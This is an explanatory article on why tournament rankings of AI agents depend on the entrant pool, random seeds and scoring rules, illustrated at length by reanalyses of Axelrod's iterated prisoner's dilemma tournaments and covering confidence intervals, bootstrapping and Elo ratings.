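# Statistical limits and opponent dependence in tournaments between AI agents

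## What a tournament score measures

A tournament between AI agents is a series of games in which the agents play one another and an organiser ranks them by the results. The political scientist Robert Axelrod ran the most famous early tournaments around 1980, with short computer programs as the players. Most tournaments in 2026 set large language models against each other at chess, poker, bargaining or programming. Each participant is called an entrant, and can be a program, a language model, or a model together with its prompt and tools. The entrant pool is the set of all entrants, including duplicates and any simple baseline programs that the organiser adds.

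The usual alternative to a tournament is a fixed test, a list of questions with known answers. *Schedule, Rank, Profile* (Plomecka, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which describes the game tournaments run by Google DeepMind and the competition platform Kaggle, points out that the questions can leak into training data, and that a test can't distinguish between models once they all score near the top. A game's difficulty comes from the opponent, so it rises as opponents improve. *Re-evaluating Evaluation* (Balduzzi, Tuyls and colleagues, 2018) observes that agents that trained far past human level by playing themselves "can only really be evaluated against each other".

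An agent's tournament score can change when its opponents change, even if the agent itself is the same program, whereas its score on a fixed test doesn't depend on who else takes the test. This effect is called opponent dependence, and a reader can't detect it from a ranking alone.

### From games to a ranking

The organiser of a tournament first averages the game results into a payoff table. The table has a row and a column for every entrant, and the cell in row i and column j holds i's average score against j. The organiser then ranks the entrants using a rule that turns each row into one number. Most of the tournaments discussed here are round robins, in which every entrant plays every other equally often. *SWE-Duel* (2026), a contest between coding agents, had ten original participants and therefore 45 pairings.

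The simplest rule is to average the row. *Population-based Evaluation in Repeated Rock-Paper-Scissors as a Benchmark for Multiagent Reinforcement Learning* (2023) defines an agent's score as its average return against a bot drawn uniformly at random from a fixed population, and fills each cell of the bots' own payoff table with the average of 1,000 episodes. In general such a score has this form:

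s_i = Σ_j w_j A_ij + error

Here A_ij is i's true average payoff against j, the value that the observed average would approach over unlimited games. The weight w_j is j's share of the opponents that i meets, and the weights add up to 1. The error arises because the agents play a finite number of games. *Multiagent Evaluation under Incomplete Information* (2019) notes that the exact payoff table is rarely known, so analysts estimate it from sampled games, and the ranking can be sensitive to the uncertainty in that estimate.

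Playing more games reduces the error in s_i but doesn't change the weights w_j, which depend on the entry list. If an organiser repeats the same round robin a million times, s_i will be very close to Σ_j w_j A_ij, with the same weights.

### A winner that changes without any luck

The prisoner's dilemma, the game Axelrod used, is a simple example of this. Two players each choose to cooperate or defect, neither knowing the other's choice. If both cooperate, each gets 3 points. If both defect, each gets 1. If one defects while the other cooperates, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Defecting always scores more, with 5 points instead of 3 if the other player cooperates and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects, yet two defectors get 1 point each when they could have had 3 (Axelrod, 1984, *The Evolution of Cooperation*).

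Other payoffs can be used if they meet two conditions, given by Knight, Campbell and colleagues (2016) in *An open framework for the reproducible study of the iterated prisoner's dilemma*: T > R > P > S, and 2R > T + S. T is the lone defector's payoff, R is the payoff for joint cooperation, P is the payoff for joint defection, and S is the lone cooperator's payoff. The second condition stops the players from doing better by taking turns exploiting each other than by cooperating steadily. With the usual values, each player averages 2.5 points a round by taking turns and 3 by cooperating steadily.

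In the iterated version, the same two players meet for many rounds and remember earlier ones, so a strategy can respond to its opponent's past moves. Three basic strategies are enough here: always cooperate, always defect, and tit for tat, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's previous move.

The entrants play games of 10 rounds, and each also plays a copy of itself, as in Axelrod's first tournament. Tit for tat and always cooperate each score 30 points against each other and against their own copies. Against always defect, tit for tat loses the first round 0 to 5, then both defect for nine rounds at 1 point each, so tit for tat finishes with 9 points and always defect with 14. Always defect scores 50 points against always cooperate, which scores 0, and 10 against its own copy.

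| Entrant | Against tit for tat | Against always defect | Against always cooperate | Average, one copy of each | Average, three copies of tit for tat |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 30 | 9 | 30 | 23.0 | 25.8 |
| Always defect | 14 | 10 | 50 | 24.7 | 20.4 |
| Always cooperate | 30 | 0 | 30 | 20.0 | 24.0 |

With one copy of each program, every weight is 1/3 and always defect wins with an average of (14 + 10 + 50)/3 = 24.7. With three copies of tit for tat, its weight rises to 3/5 and the other two fall to 1/5 each. Tit for tat then averages (3 × 30 + 9 + 30)/5 = 25.8, and always defect drops from first to last with (3 × 14 + 10 + 50)/5 = 20.4. None of these programs randomises, so playing more games would not change the averages. The payoff table is also the same in both tournaments. Always defect won the first because it scores 50 against always cooperate, and that pairing has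 a weight of only 1/5 in the second, down from 1/3.

With two copies instead of three, tit for tat still leads always defect, 24.75 to 22. The scores also depend on whether self-play counts. In the pool with one copy of each, leaving out the games between an entrant and its own copy raises always defect's score to 32 and lowers tit for tat's to 19.5.

Neither of the two pools gives the right answer unless someone can say which opponents the strategy is meant to face, and a payoff table doesn't show this. In practice, someone with a stake in the result often chooses the opponents. Knight and colleagues complain that researchers often study a new strategy in isolation, against opponents that its creator picked.

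The ranking rule can also change the winner. If the organiser counts games won instead of points, always defect comes first in either pool because it beats both of the other strategies. *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?* (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015) stresses that tit for tat can never finish a game ahead of its opponent, so it wins no games.

Ranking strategies by average score can give a very different order from ranking them by wins, as in a 19-strategy tournament that the biologists Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin ran in 2012. According to *Overview of past Tournaments*, part of the documentation for the Axelrod library, an open-source package for such contests, ZDGTFT-2 had the best average score but came 16th by wins. This strategy forgives one defection in eight after a round in which it cooperated. Extort-2, which gives up joint points to stay ahead of its opponent, came 2nd by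 wins and 18th by score. But in a much larger pool, Knight and colleagues found some strategies, including Looker Up, that did well on both measures.

### Where chance comes in

Many entrants do randomise, and their scores then vary by chance. A computer program draws its random numbers from a generator that starts from a number called the seed. The same seed gives the same draws, whether they decide a player's moves or the cards on the table. In 1997 Bruno Beaufils and colleagues published the scores of a strategy named Gradual in games of 1,000 rounds against twelve opponents, including a copy of itself. According to the Axelrod library's documentation, its maintainers replayed the games with their own seed and got identical scores against eleven of the opponents. Against the twelfth, which cooperates or defects at random, Gradual scored 2,763 instead of the original 2,815.

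Language models also introduce chance. A model writes one token (a word or a piece of one) at a time. It gives every possible next token a probability, and usually a random draw determines which one it writes. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes how a different token may lead to a different action, which changes what the agent observes next, so that two runs of the same agent can diverge completely. *Age of LLM* (2026), a strategy-game benchmark for language models, describes its leaderboard as preliminary, partly because one randomly drawn token can decide a match.

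According to Hydari and Iqbal, fixing the seed reproduces a run only if the model, its exact input, the sampling procedure and the numerical details of the computation are also the same, and customers of a commercial service don't control those numerical details.

*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a 2025 article by the AI company Thinking Machines, reports a test in which one open model was asked the same question 1,000 times and gave 80 different answers. The test used temperature 0, a setting at which the model always takes the most probable token instead of drawing one at random. All 1,000 answers agreed for the first 102 tokens; at the next one, 992 gave Richard Feynman's birthplace as Queens and 8 as New York City. The article traces the differences to the load on the server. The load affects how many requests the software groups together, and the size of the group changes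 the order in which the software adds numbers, which changes the rounding errors. After the company rewrote the relevant code, all 1,000 answers were identical.

The organiser of a language model tournament can usually fix the cards and the starting positions, but not the play. In mirrored play, which card players call duplicate play, two entrants play the same random situation twice with the sides swapped, so the luck of the draw largely cancels. This also deals with the advantage of a seat, which can be large. In data that Plomecka and colleagues cite for Dark Hex, a board game with hidden moves, the first mover won 61.6% of 2,424 games. Mirroring doesn't remove the luck in the entrants' own sampling, but playing more games reduces its effect.

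### How large the error is

If an entrant wins a share p of n independent games, the standard error of that share is √(p(1−p)/n). This is the typical distance between the observed share and the share the entrant would win over an unlimited number of games. For 60 wins in 100 games, the standard error is √(0.6 × 0.4/100) = 0.049, or about 5 percentage points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed share, which here gives 50.4% to 69.6%. Playing four times as many games halves the width of the interval, so 240 wins in 400 games give 55.2% to 64.8%.

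A ranking depends on the gaps between entrants, which are less certain than the scores themselves. Suppose a second entrant won 50 of its own 100 games against the field. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of a difference between two independent scores as the square root of the sum of their squared standard errors, which is 7 points here. The 10-point lead then has an interval from about −4 to +24, so the second-place entrant may well be the better one against this field.

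The 95% describes the method rather than any single interval. If someone repeated the whole study many times and computed an interval each time, 95% of the intervals should contain the true value. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, checked whether the standard formula achieves this rate, using simulated tests with known true values. At 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true value only 92.5% of the time, and the formula did worse with fewer questions. If an entrant wins all 10 of its games, p = 1 and the formula gives a standard error of zero, even though its true win rate is still uncertain after 10 games. Bowyer and colleagues recommend alternatives such as the Wilson interval, which is designed for win-or-lose data and runs from 72% to 100% for 10 wins in 10 games.

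There is often no simple formula for the uncertainty in a ranking or a fitted rating, so analysts use the bootstrap. From a list of 400 matches, for example, they draw 400 at random with replacement, so that some matches appear more than once and others not at all, and recompute the whole ranking. They repeat this perhaps 1,000 times and take the middle 95% of an entrant's recomputed ratings as its interval. The method needs a reasonable number of matches. An entrant that won all 10 of its matches never loses in a redraw, so the bootstrap shows no uncertainty in its win rate.

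The bootstrap also can't measure variation from conditions that were never run. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026), which rates versions of a model from stored match records, is unusually explicit that its intervals leave out fresh generations, new training seeds, a change of judge and any redesign of the tournament. In the score formula, the bootstrap estimates the error but treats the entry list behind the w_j as fixed. Even if the interval is very narrow, a slightly different pool could therefore produce a different winner.

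Both methods depend on counting independent units correctly. The n in the formula is the number of these units, the smallest pieces of data that can be treated as separate draws. Moves within a match are not independent. When tit for tat plays always defect, every round after the first is predetermined, so a game of 200 rounds provides no more evidence than a game of 10. Matches between language models are less deterministic, but an early blunder or betrayal still affects the rest of the match.

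Miller measured the same problem on DROP, a reading test whose 9,622 questions are based on only 588 passages. Treating every question as independent gave a standard error of 0.44 points, while accounting for the shared passages gave 1.34, about three times as much. In a tournament, the independent unit is often the whole match, and under mirrored play it is the pair of matches on the same seed. The organiser has to record which results belong together, because a list of winners and losers doesn't contain that information. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* had this problem because its stored table no longer showed which matches shared a prompt.

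Miller treats the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger hypothetical set, and splits the variance of a score into a part due to which questions were drawn and a part due to randomness in the answers. Asking the same questions again reduces only the second part, so in his worked example repetition can remove at most two thirds of the variance. The same reasoning applies to tournaments, with opponents in place of questions. Anyone who wants to know how an entrant would do against opponents in general eventually gains little from replaying the same nine, and needs new ones. This assumes that entrants resemble a random sample, but organisers mostly take whichever models are on the market or whoever signs up.

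### Ratings: Bradley–Terry and Elo

Row averages become unfair when entrants have played different opponents. *Age of LLM* warns that its points per match are not comparable between models for this reason, and adds a second ranking from a Bradley–Terry model, now the standard tool in arenas of language models. The model gives each entrant i a single positive strength γ_i and assumes that

P(i beats j) = γ_i / (γ_i + γ_j)

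A computer then finds the strengths that make the observed results most probable. Draws usually count as half a win for each side. The Elo rating is the same strength on the scale that chess players use, R_i = 400 log₁₀ γ_i, which turns the formula into

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(R_i − R_j)/400))

Only differences between ratings matter, and a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. If A beats B three times out of four, the odds are 3 to 1 and A's lead is 400 log₁₀ 3 = 191 points. If B beats C at odds of 2 to 1, B leads C by 120 points. The model then predicts that A leads C by 311 points, even if they have never played each other. That lead means odds of 6 to 1, or a win for A in 86% of games.

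Chess federations traditionally update Elo ratings after each game. The winner takes points from the loser equal to a fixed multiplier (often 16 or 32) times the difference between the actual and predicted results. With a multiplier of 32, beating an equally rated player earns 16 points. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains that these ratings depend on the order of the games and recommends a Bradley–Terry fit, which uses all the results at once, whenever the full record is available.

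The fit corrects for an uneven schedule, but it removes opponent dependence only if one number per entrant describes the results. In that case, a newcomer changes the gaps between the others only through chance. Otherwise, as when the pool contains a cycle (A tends to beat B, B tends to beat C, and C tends to beat A), the gaps shift with the entry list, and adding clones of an entrant can lower the ratings of those it tends to beat and raise the ratings of those that tend to beat it. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that the fitted ratings make each entrant's predicted total of wins equal its actual total. In a full round robin, the order by Bradley–Terry strength is therefore the order by share of games won, which still depends on the weights w_j. Plomecka and colleagues accordingly describe their own ratings, which are based on 147,015 games, as "conditional on the model pool".

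A tournament might have had a different winner with another random seed, another pool of entrants, or another scoring rule applied to the same games. Standard errors and bootstraps address the effect of the seed, provided they count independent units. Anyone with the payoff table can also check how the result changes when the existing entrants are weighted differently, but not how it would change with an entrant that never played.

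## Axelrod's first tournament and the entrants that decided it

In 1979 Axelrod invited 14 scientists who had studied the prisoner's dilemma to submit programs for an iterated tournament. He added a fifteenth program, RANDOM, which cooperates or defects with equal probability on each move. Each program played 200 moves against every other program and against a copy of itself, for the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 points. Axelrod ran the round robin five times to reduce the effect of chance, since some programs randomised their moves, and ranked the programs by total points. The entrants knew the scoring rule and the length of a game in advance, and knew that their programs would play RANDOM and a copy of themselves.

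In a game of 200 moves, two programs that always cooperate earn 600 points each, and two that always defect earn 200 each. The psychologist Anatol Rapoport submitted tit for tat, the simplest of the 14 programs, and it won with an average of 504.5 points a game. A program by Nicolaus Tideman and Paula Chieruzzi came second with 500.5.

*Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980) presented the results as a "primer" on how to play the game effectively. Axelrod called a program nice if it was never the first to defect. The eight nice programs took the top eight places, with averages from 472 to 504.5, and the best of the others averaged 401. After tit for tat also won a second, larger tournament, Axelrod attributed its success to four properties in *The Evolution of Cooperation*. It is nice, retaliates at once against a defection, forgives as soon as the opponent cooperates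 again, and behaves in a way that an opponent can easily understand.

Two of the eight programs are nice only until the end of the game. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program earned 600 points against tit for tat, which earned 595. Those scores result if both cooperate for 198 moves (594 points each) and Tideman and Chieruzzi's program then defects twice, scoring 5 points to 0 on move 199 and 1 point each on move 200. A program by Stein and Rapoport did the same. Both programs could do this because everyone knew that the game would stop after move 200.

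### Kingmakers

Axelrod observed that two lower-ranked programs, James Graaskamp's (9th) and Leslie Downing's (10th), largely determined the order of the nice programs. He called these two kingmakers, meaning entrants that don't win but whose games largely decide which other entrant does.

Rapoport and colleagues reprint the score of every pairing. The lead author is Amnon Rapoport, not Anatol Rapoport, who submitted tit for tat. The table here groups those scores for the eight nice programs. The first four numeric columns give points earned against different groups of opponents, and the last four give averages per game.

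| Program | Against the eight nice programs | Against Graaskamp | Against Downing | Against the other five | All 15 opponents | Without Graaskamp | Without Downing | Without both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tit for tat | 4,790 | 597 | 597 | 1,584 | 504.5 | 497.9 | 497.9 | 490.3 |
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 4,793 | 310 | 601 | 1,803 | 500.5 | 514.1 | 493.3 | 507.4 |
| Nydegger | 4,790 | 433 | 158 | 1,907 | 485.9 | 489.6 | 509.3 | 515.2 |
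| Grofman | 4,789 | 376 | 309 | 1,763 | 482.5 | 490.1 | 494.9 | 504.0 |
| Shubik | 4,790 | 348 | 271 | 1,802 | 480.7 | 490.2 | 495.7 | 507.1 |
| Stein and Rapoport | 4,794 | 319 | 200 | 1,853 | 477.7 | 489.1 | 497.6 | 511.3 |
| Friedman | 4,790 | 307 | 207 | 1,798 | 473.5 | 485.4 | 492.5 | 506.8 |
| Davis | 4,790 | 307 | 194 | 1,786 | 471.8 | 483.6 | 491.6 | 505.8 |

The eight scored almost the same against one another. Tit for tat did worst of the eight against the five opponents other than the kingmakers, Graaskamp and Downing, partly because it doesn't exploit an opponent that ignores what it does. It earned 441 points against RANDOM, while Friedman's program, which defects for the rest of the game after the opponent's first defection, earned 598. Tit for tat's whole lead came from the two kingmakers, against which it earned a total of 1,194 points. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program earned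 911 against them, and the other six earned between 501 and 685.

Downing's program chooses its moves by estimating how its opponent responds to them. According to the documentation of the Axelrod-Python library, whose developers rebuilt the entrants from Axelrod's descriptions, the program keeps two running estimates: α, the chance that the opponent cooperates after the program has cooperated, and β, the chance that the opponent cooperates after the program has defected. The expected payoff is 3α for cooperating and 5β + (1 − β) for defecting, and the program makes whichever move has the higher value. Both estimates start at 1/2, which gives 1.5 for cooperating and 3 for defecting, so the program begins by defecting.

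Tit for tat corrects this impression quickly. In the library's version, Downing's program defects on the first two moves, tit for tat answers with a defection, and Downing's program cooperates from the third move on. Each side earns 6 points in the first three moves instead of 9, and they cooperate for the remaining 197. Both finish with 597, as in the published table. Friedman's program never cooperates again after the opening defection, so Downing's program has no reason to cooperate and Friedman's ends with 207. Nydegger's program was too forgiving and earned 158 points to Downing's 398, which means Downing's program defected while Nydegger's cooperated on 48 more moves than the reverse.

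Graaskamp's program plays tit for tat for 50 moves, defects on move 51 and then plays five more moves of tit for tat. It then checks whether the opponent is RANDOM, tit for tat, its own twin or ANALOGY, a program from a preliminary tournament. It defects against RANDOM from then on and plays tit for tat against the other three. Against any other program it defects once every 5 to 15 moves, in an attempt to go undetected. Tit for tat therefore did well partly because Graaskamp had written a special case for it. The other nice programs were not on the list, and none of them earned more than 433 points against Graaskamp's program.

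### Removing one entrant

The published scores are enough to calculate how the tournament would have turned out without any one of the 15 programs. Leaving out a program removes only its own games. The other games stay the same, since no program's moves depend on which other programs are in the tournament.

Tit for tat earned 7,568 points over its 15 pairings, and Tideman and Chieruzzi's program earned 7,507, so tit for tat won by about 4 points per pairing. Without Graaskamp's program, tit for tat loses 597 points and averages (7,568 − 597)/14 = 497.9. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program loses only 310 and averages (7,507 − 310)/14 = 514.1, so it wins by about 16 points per pairing.

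Without Downing, Nydegger's program wins with 509.3 and tit for tat is second. With both kingmakers removed, Nydegger's program wins with 515.2 and tit for tat comes last of the eight. Removing any other single opponent leaves tit for tat in first place, so the result is fairly robust to most changes in the entry list but very sensitive to two.

Rapoport and colleagues object to the ranking on principle because they think an effective strategy should be one that earns a player the most in repeated interaction with a given opponent, regardless of games between other pairs. Yet tit for tat finished ahead of Nydegger's program because Nydegger's did badly against Downing's, in a game that didn't involve tit for tat. They are right that ranks depend on such games, but this is true of any ranking, because a ranking compares an entrant with others. An organiser who wants to avoid this can report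 the scores by opponent.

### Other formats and other ways to count

Rapoport and colleagues also reused the 1980 scores in a two-stage format. They divided the 15 programs into three groups of five, ran a round robin within each group, and sent the three winners to a final round robin. They computed the result for all 756,756 ways to divide the programs into numbered groups.

| Program | Reached the final | Won the final |
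|---|---|---|
| Tideman and Chieruzzi | 41.4% | 30.0% |
| Stein and Rapoport | 39.9% | 24.8% |
| Tit for tat | 42.1% | 11.0% |
| Nydegger | 41.5% | 10.2% |
| Grofman | 31.0% | 10.0% |

Tit for tat reached the final more often than any other program, but won only about a quarter of its finals. The kingmakers were usually eliminated in the group stage, so in the final tit for tat mostly faced two other nice programs, against which it has no advantage.

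The margins in these finals are tiny. In the first example that Rapoport and colleagues describe, the finalists were tit for tat, Nydegger's program and Stein and Rapoport's program. Counting self-play, Stein and Rapoport's program earned 600 + 600 + 596 = 1,796 points and the other two earned 1,795 each. It won by one point because it defected on the last two moves. The two programs that defect this way won more than half of all the finals. The reanalysis shows that the format changes the winner, but it is weak evidence that these two programs play the iterated game better than tit for tat.

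Counting games won instead of points has a much larger effect. Tit for tat, which never wins a game, drops to last place. Johann Joss's program, which came 12th on points, moves up to first. It plays like tit for tat except that it defects after one in ten of the opponent's cooperations, and the pair scores give it 12 wins in 14 games. (The text of the reanalysis credits the 12 wins to Scott Feld's program, but the scores give Feld's only 10.)

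Rapoport and colleagues compared the two rankings using a Spearman correlation, which is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposite ones. They obtained −0.10, which is indistinguishable from zero with only 15 programs. In a 2004 contest with 223 programs, the correlation was −0.45, so programs that won more games tended to earn fewer points. That contest included random errors in the moves and let each competitor enter several programs, which strongly affected who won.

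Rapoport and colleagues find it odd that Axelrod ranked programs by total points, since football leagues and chess tournaments rank by results, not by goals scored or pieces captured. But in a prisoner's dilemma the points are the payoffs. A program that wins a game by 230 to 225, as Joss's did against tit for tat, does much worse than one that draws 600 to 600. Axelrod had also told the entrants to maximise their total points. Rapoport and colleagues reply that, judging by the descriptions, most of the programs were designed to beat the opponent in front of them. If so, those entrants misjudged the task, and their low scores were fair.

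### Different payoffs

The payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 are one choice among infinitely many that make a prisoner's dilemma, and changing them clearly changes how players behave. Rapoport and colleagues cite experiments from the 1960s in which Anatol Rapoport and Al Chammah compared seven versions of the game and saw cooperation range from 26.8% to 77.4%. Rapoport and colleagues conjecture that tit for tat might not have won Axelrod's tournament if a lone defector had received 200 points and a lone cooperator −200, with 1 point each for joint cooperation and −1 each for joint defection.

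They didn't test this, but the answer follows from the published scores if we assume every program would have made the same moves. Under the original payoffs, the difference between two players' scores is five times the difference between their numbers of lone defections. Tideman and Chieruzzi's program beat RANDOM by 573 to 142, so it made about 86 more lone defections than RANDOM. Those would be worth about 17,000 points under the new payoffs, and the program's total over all its games would be at least 25,000. Tit for tat never defects alone more often than its opponent, so it could score at most 200 points a game, or 3,000 in total.

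The assumption is strong, because Downing's program uses the payoffs to choose its moves and the contestants might have written different programs for such a game. The example is also extreme, with payoffs that make exploiting RANDOM more important than everything else. The published table isn't enough to answer the same question for milder changes in general, because it lists total points and not how often each outcome occurred.

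Rapoport and colleagues also cite as evidence Kretz (2011), *A Round-Robin Tournament of the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*. Kretz entered every possible non-random strategy with a given short memory, ran the tournaments under 17 sets of payoffs, and found that the winner changed with the payoffs. These pools have little in common with Axelrod's. The smallest contained the eight strategies that look only at the opponent's last move, and always defect had the highest total there under all 17 sets when self-play counted. The payoffs affected which strategy won in that pool only when Kretz repeatedly removed the below-average strategies and recalculated the scores. Tit for tat then won under eight of the 17 sets, but not under Axelrod's payoffs.

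### Rebuilding the tournament

*Reviving, reproducing, and revisiting Axelrod's second tournament* (Knight, Campbell and colleagues, 2025) explains that only the published report of the first tournament survives. The source code is lost, so nobody can rerun the original contest. In 2019 the mathematician Vincent Knight ran a tournament with the library's versions of all 15 programs, using 500 repetitions instead of five. He reported in *Not reproducing Axelrod's first tournament* (2019), on the blog Un peu de math, that Grofman's program came first and tit for tat came eighth. Only the programs in 9th, 10th and 15th place kept their original ranks.

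The top eight scores were close together. The median for Grofman's program was 2.53 points a move, and the program in fifth place had 2.46. Knight suggests that the rebuilt programs may differ from the originals, or that Axelrod's five repetitions were too few to average out chance. He considers programming errors in the library unlikely.

Good evidence supports the first explanation. Knight's version of Grofman's program cooperated for two moves and copied the opponent for the next five before its main rule took over. In the description that the library now quotes from Axelrod's 1980 paper, the program has no such opening. It cooperates with probability 2/7 if the players made different moves in the previous round, and always cooperates otherwise. According to the Axelrod-Python release notes, the developers rewrote the first-tournament programs two versions after the one Knight used, and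 corrected Downing's program in the version after that.

Even the rewritten code may not match the original programs. The developers had no information on ANALOGY, and they gave the anonymous entrant a fixed random chance of cooperating between 30% and 70%. The doubt about Graaskamp's program matters more because that program is a kingmaker. When it defects on move 51, tit for tat retaliates on move 52, Graaskamp's program copies that on move 53, and the two take turns defecting. Over each pair of such moves, each side scores one point less than it would by cooperating. The published score of 597 therefore fits three pairs, moves 51 to 56, followed by a return to cooperation. In the library's code, Graaskamp's program recognises tit for tat after move 56 and then plays tit for tat itself, so the alternation continues to move 200 and both finish with 525. This lowers tit for tat's total by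 72 points, more than the 61 by which it won in 1980.

Chance also affects who wins. Axelrod-Python's *Running Axelrod's First Tournament* shows three runs of the rewritten programs that differ only in the seed, each with five repetitions, as in Axelrod's tournament. Stein and Rapoport's program wins one, tit for tat another and Grofman's program the third. The tutorial says that tit for tat typically doesn't win. Tit for tat's expected score against RANDOM is about 449 points a game, and a five-game average typically differs from this by 6 or 7 points. The published figure is 441. Its scores against Joss's program vary more, because a random defection can end the cooperation early or late.

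In 1980, tit for tat led by 4 points a game in one run of five repetitions. The reconstructions make it hard to treat that lead as proof that tit for tat was better than the programs just behind it, though they can't establish which program should have won.

### The case for niceness

Axelrod's broader claim, that nice programs do well, holds up much better. The eight nice programs won 99.7% of the regrouped tournaments. They also took the top eight places in Knight's reconstruction and in all three of the library's published runs, in a different order each time.

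Knight also simulated what happens if successful strategies spread. In this model, known as the replicator dynamics, x_i is strategy i's share of the population, and it changes at the rate

dx_i/dt = x_i (s_i − s̄)

where s_i is strategy i's average score against the current population and s̄ is the average score of everyone in it. The weights w_j from the score formula are now the shares x_j, which change as the simulation runs. Knight started all 15 programs with equal shares. The same eight survived, and the rate of cooperation approached 100%.

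A classroom experiment with new entrants gives some support. In *Axelrod's Round-Robin Contest in a Classroom Setting*, Yamamoto (2024) repeated the 1980 design with eleven student programs, plus tit for tat and RANDOM, and ran it 30 times. Tit for tat came fifth, and the six nice programs took the top six places. The winner was a variant of Downing's program that starts by cooperating. However, the students had read Axelrod's book, so they already knew that nice programs had done well.

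Nice programs score well in these pools because so many of the other entrants are nice and retaliate. In 1980 a nice program collected about 4,790 points from the eight nice programs, while Graaskamp's, the best of the programs that weren't nice, got 3,005 from them. The advantage shrinks when there are fewer such partners, and it can disappear. In Kretz's pool of eight simple strategies, several keep cooperating no matter how often the opponent defects, and always defect scored highest under Axelrod's payoffs.

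## Axelrod's second tournament, replayed with new seeds and new entrants

Before his second tournament, Axelrod gave every entrant a detailed analysis of the first, so they could design their programs around its lessons, as he explains in *More Effective Choice in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Axelrod, 1980). He received 62 programs from six countries and added RANDOM, which brought the field to 63. He invited the original game theorists again, but recruited most entrants through announcements in magazines for users of small computers. The entrants ranged from a ten-year-old hobbyist to university professors. The rules let anyone enter any program, even one someone else had written, but only Anatol Rapoport entered tit for tat, and it won again.

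The payoffs were the same as before, but the entrants no longer knew when a game would stop. Under the rules, each move had a 0.00346 chance of being the last, which gives a median length of 200 moves. In practice, Axelrod drew five lengths in advance (63, 77, 151, 156 and 308 moves), and every pair of programs played one game of each length. These lengths average 151 moves, so two programs that always cooperate with each other each earn an average of 453 points per game. Tit for tat averaged 434.73, Danny Champion's program 433.88 and Otto Borufsen's 431.77.

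The analysis Axelrod sent out described three programs that would have won the first tournament if anyone had entered them. One was tit for two tats, which defects only after two defections in a row. The biologist John Maynard Smith entered it in the second tournament, where it came 24th. Another was a version of Downing's program that starts out expecting the opponent to respond to cooperation. Two people entered this version, and both entries finished in the bottom half.

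These forgiving programs did badly because other entrants had written programs to exploit them. David Gladstein's Tester defects on the first move. If the opponent retaliates, Tester cooperates once and then plays tit for tat. Otherwise it cooperates on the next two moves and then defects on every other move. Tester never defects twice in a row, so tit for two tats never retaliates and earns only about 227 points in an average game. Tit for tat, which retaliates at once, earned 452. Games against Tester account for less than 4 of the 27 points by which tit for two tats trailed tit for tat overall, so many other programs must have exploited it too. The exploiters also did badly because enough opponents retaliated. Tester came 46th, and 14 of the top 15 programs were nice.

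### Axelrod's own robustness checks

Axelrod wanted to know whether tit for tat would also have won with a different mix of opponents. He found that he could predict a program's average score, T, quite accurately from its scores against just five of the 63 programs:

T = 120.0 + 0.202 S₆ + 0.198 S₃₀ + 0.110 S₃₅ + 0.072 S₄₆ + 0.086 S₂₇

Here S₆ is the program's score against the entrant that came 6th, and so on. The formula explains 96% of the variance in the scores. Axelrod treated each of the five entrants in the formula as the representative of a group of similar opponents, and the part of a score that the formula misses as a sixth group. He then calculated the scores in six hypothetical tournaments, each with one group five times as large, by adding four times that group's contribution to every program's score.

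Tit for tat won five of the six hypothetical tournaments and came second in the one that enlarged the group represented by Revised State Transition. That program, which placed 30th in the real tournament, estimates how its opponent responds and chooses the most profitable reply. Robert Leyland's program placed 49th in the real tournament but earned 90 points more than tit for tat against Revised State Transition. Enlarging the group raises Leyland's score to 385.0 + 4 × 0.198 × 543 = 815 and tit for tat's to 434.7 + 4 × 0.198 × 453 = 794.

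Some of the six tests could hardly have gone against tit for tat, although Axelrod calls this a very strong result. Three of the five representatives are nice, and every nice program scored exactly 453 against each of them. Enlarging one of those groups adds the same amount to every nice program's score, so it can't change their order. In the tournament that enlarged the unexplained part of the scores, tit for tat beat Champion's program by only about half a point.

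Axelrod also simulated a long series of tournaments in which successful programs become more common. Each generation multiplies a program's share of the population by s_i / s̄, its average score divided by the population's average. This is a step-by-step version of the replicator dynamics that Knight later applied to the first tournament. Tit for tat led throughout, and after 1,000 generations it was still growing faster than any other program. Paul Harrington's program, the only one in the top 15 that wasn't nice, grew for about 200 generations, then died out as the programs it exploited disappeared.

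Both checks change how often the existing 63 programs meet one another. Neither adds a new opponent.

### Reviving the Fortran programs

The programs from the second tournament survive, unlike those from the first, as Fortran code in a single file on a University of Michigan website. Axelrod's final tournament code and his random seed are lost, so nobody can repeat the tournament exactly. In October 2025 Knight and colleagues published the closest thing to a rerun.

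They made only the changes that a modern compiler requires, and wrote an adapter that connects the Fortran functions to the Axelrod-Python library. On every move, the adapter gives a function the opponent's last move, its own last move, the move number, both scores and a random number. The function returns 0 to cooperate or 1 to defect. Running this code avoids the guesswork that weakened the reconstructions of the first tournament. But the code may differ in some details from what ran in 1980, since its comments record edits Axelrod made in 1993.

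Knight and colleagues replayed the tournament 25,000 times with the original five game lengths. Tit for tat had the highest average score, and Roger Hotz's program came last, as in 1980. Of the 63 programs, 40 changed rank, most of them by only one to three places. Champion's program was the big exception near the top, falling from 2nd to 12th.

Champion's program cooperates for ten moves and copies the opponent for the next fifteen. After that it defects only if the opponent has just defected, the opponent's cooperation rate is below 60%, and a random number between 0 and 1 exceeds that rate. The program counts the opponent's cooperative moves in a variable called ICOOP, but the surviving code never sets it to zero at the start of a game. If the count carries over from the previous game, the program overestimates how cooperative its new opponent is and retaliates too rarely. Knight and colleagues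 fixed the error before running their replays but couldn't establish whether it affected the 1980 result. It would have had no effect if Axelrod ran each game separately.

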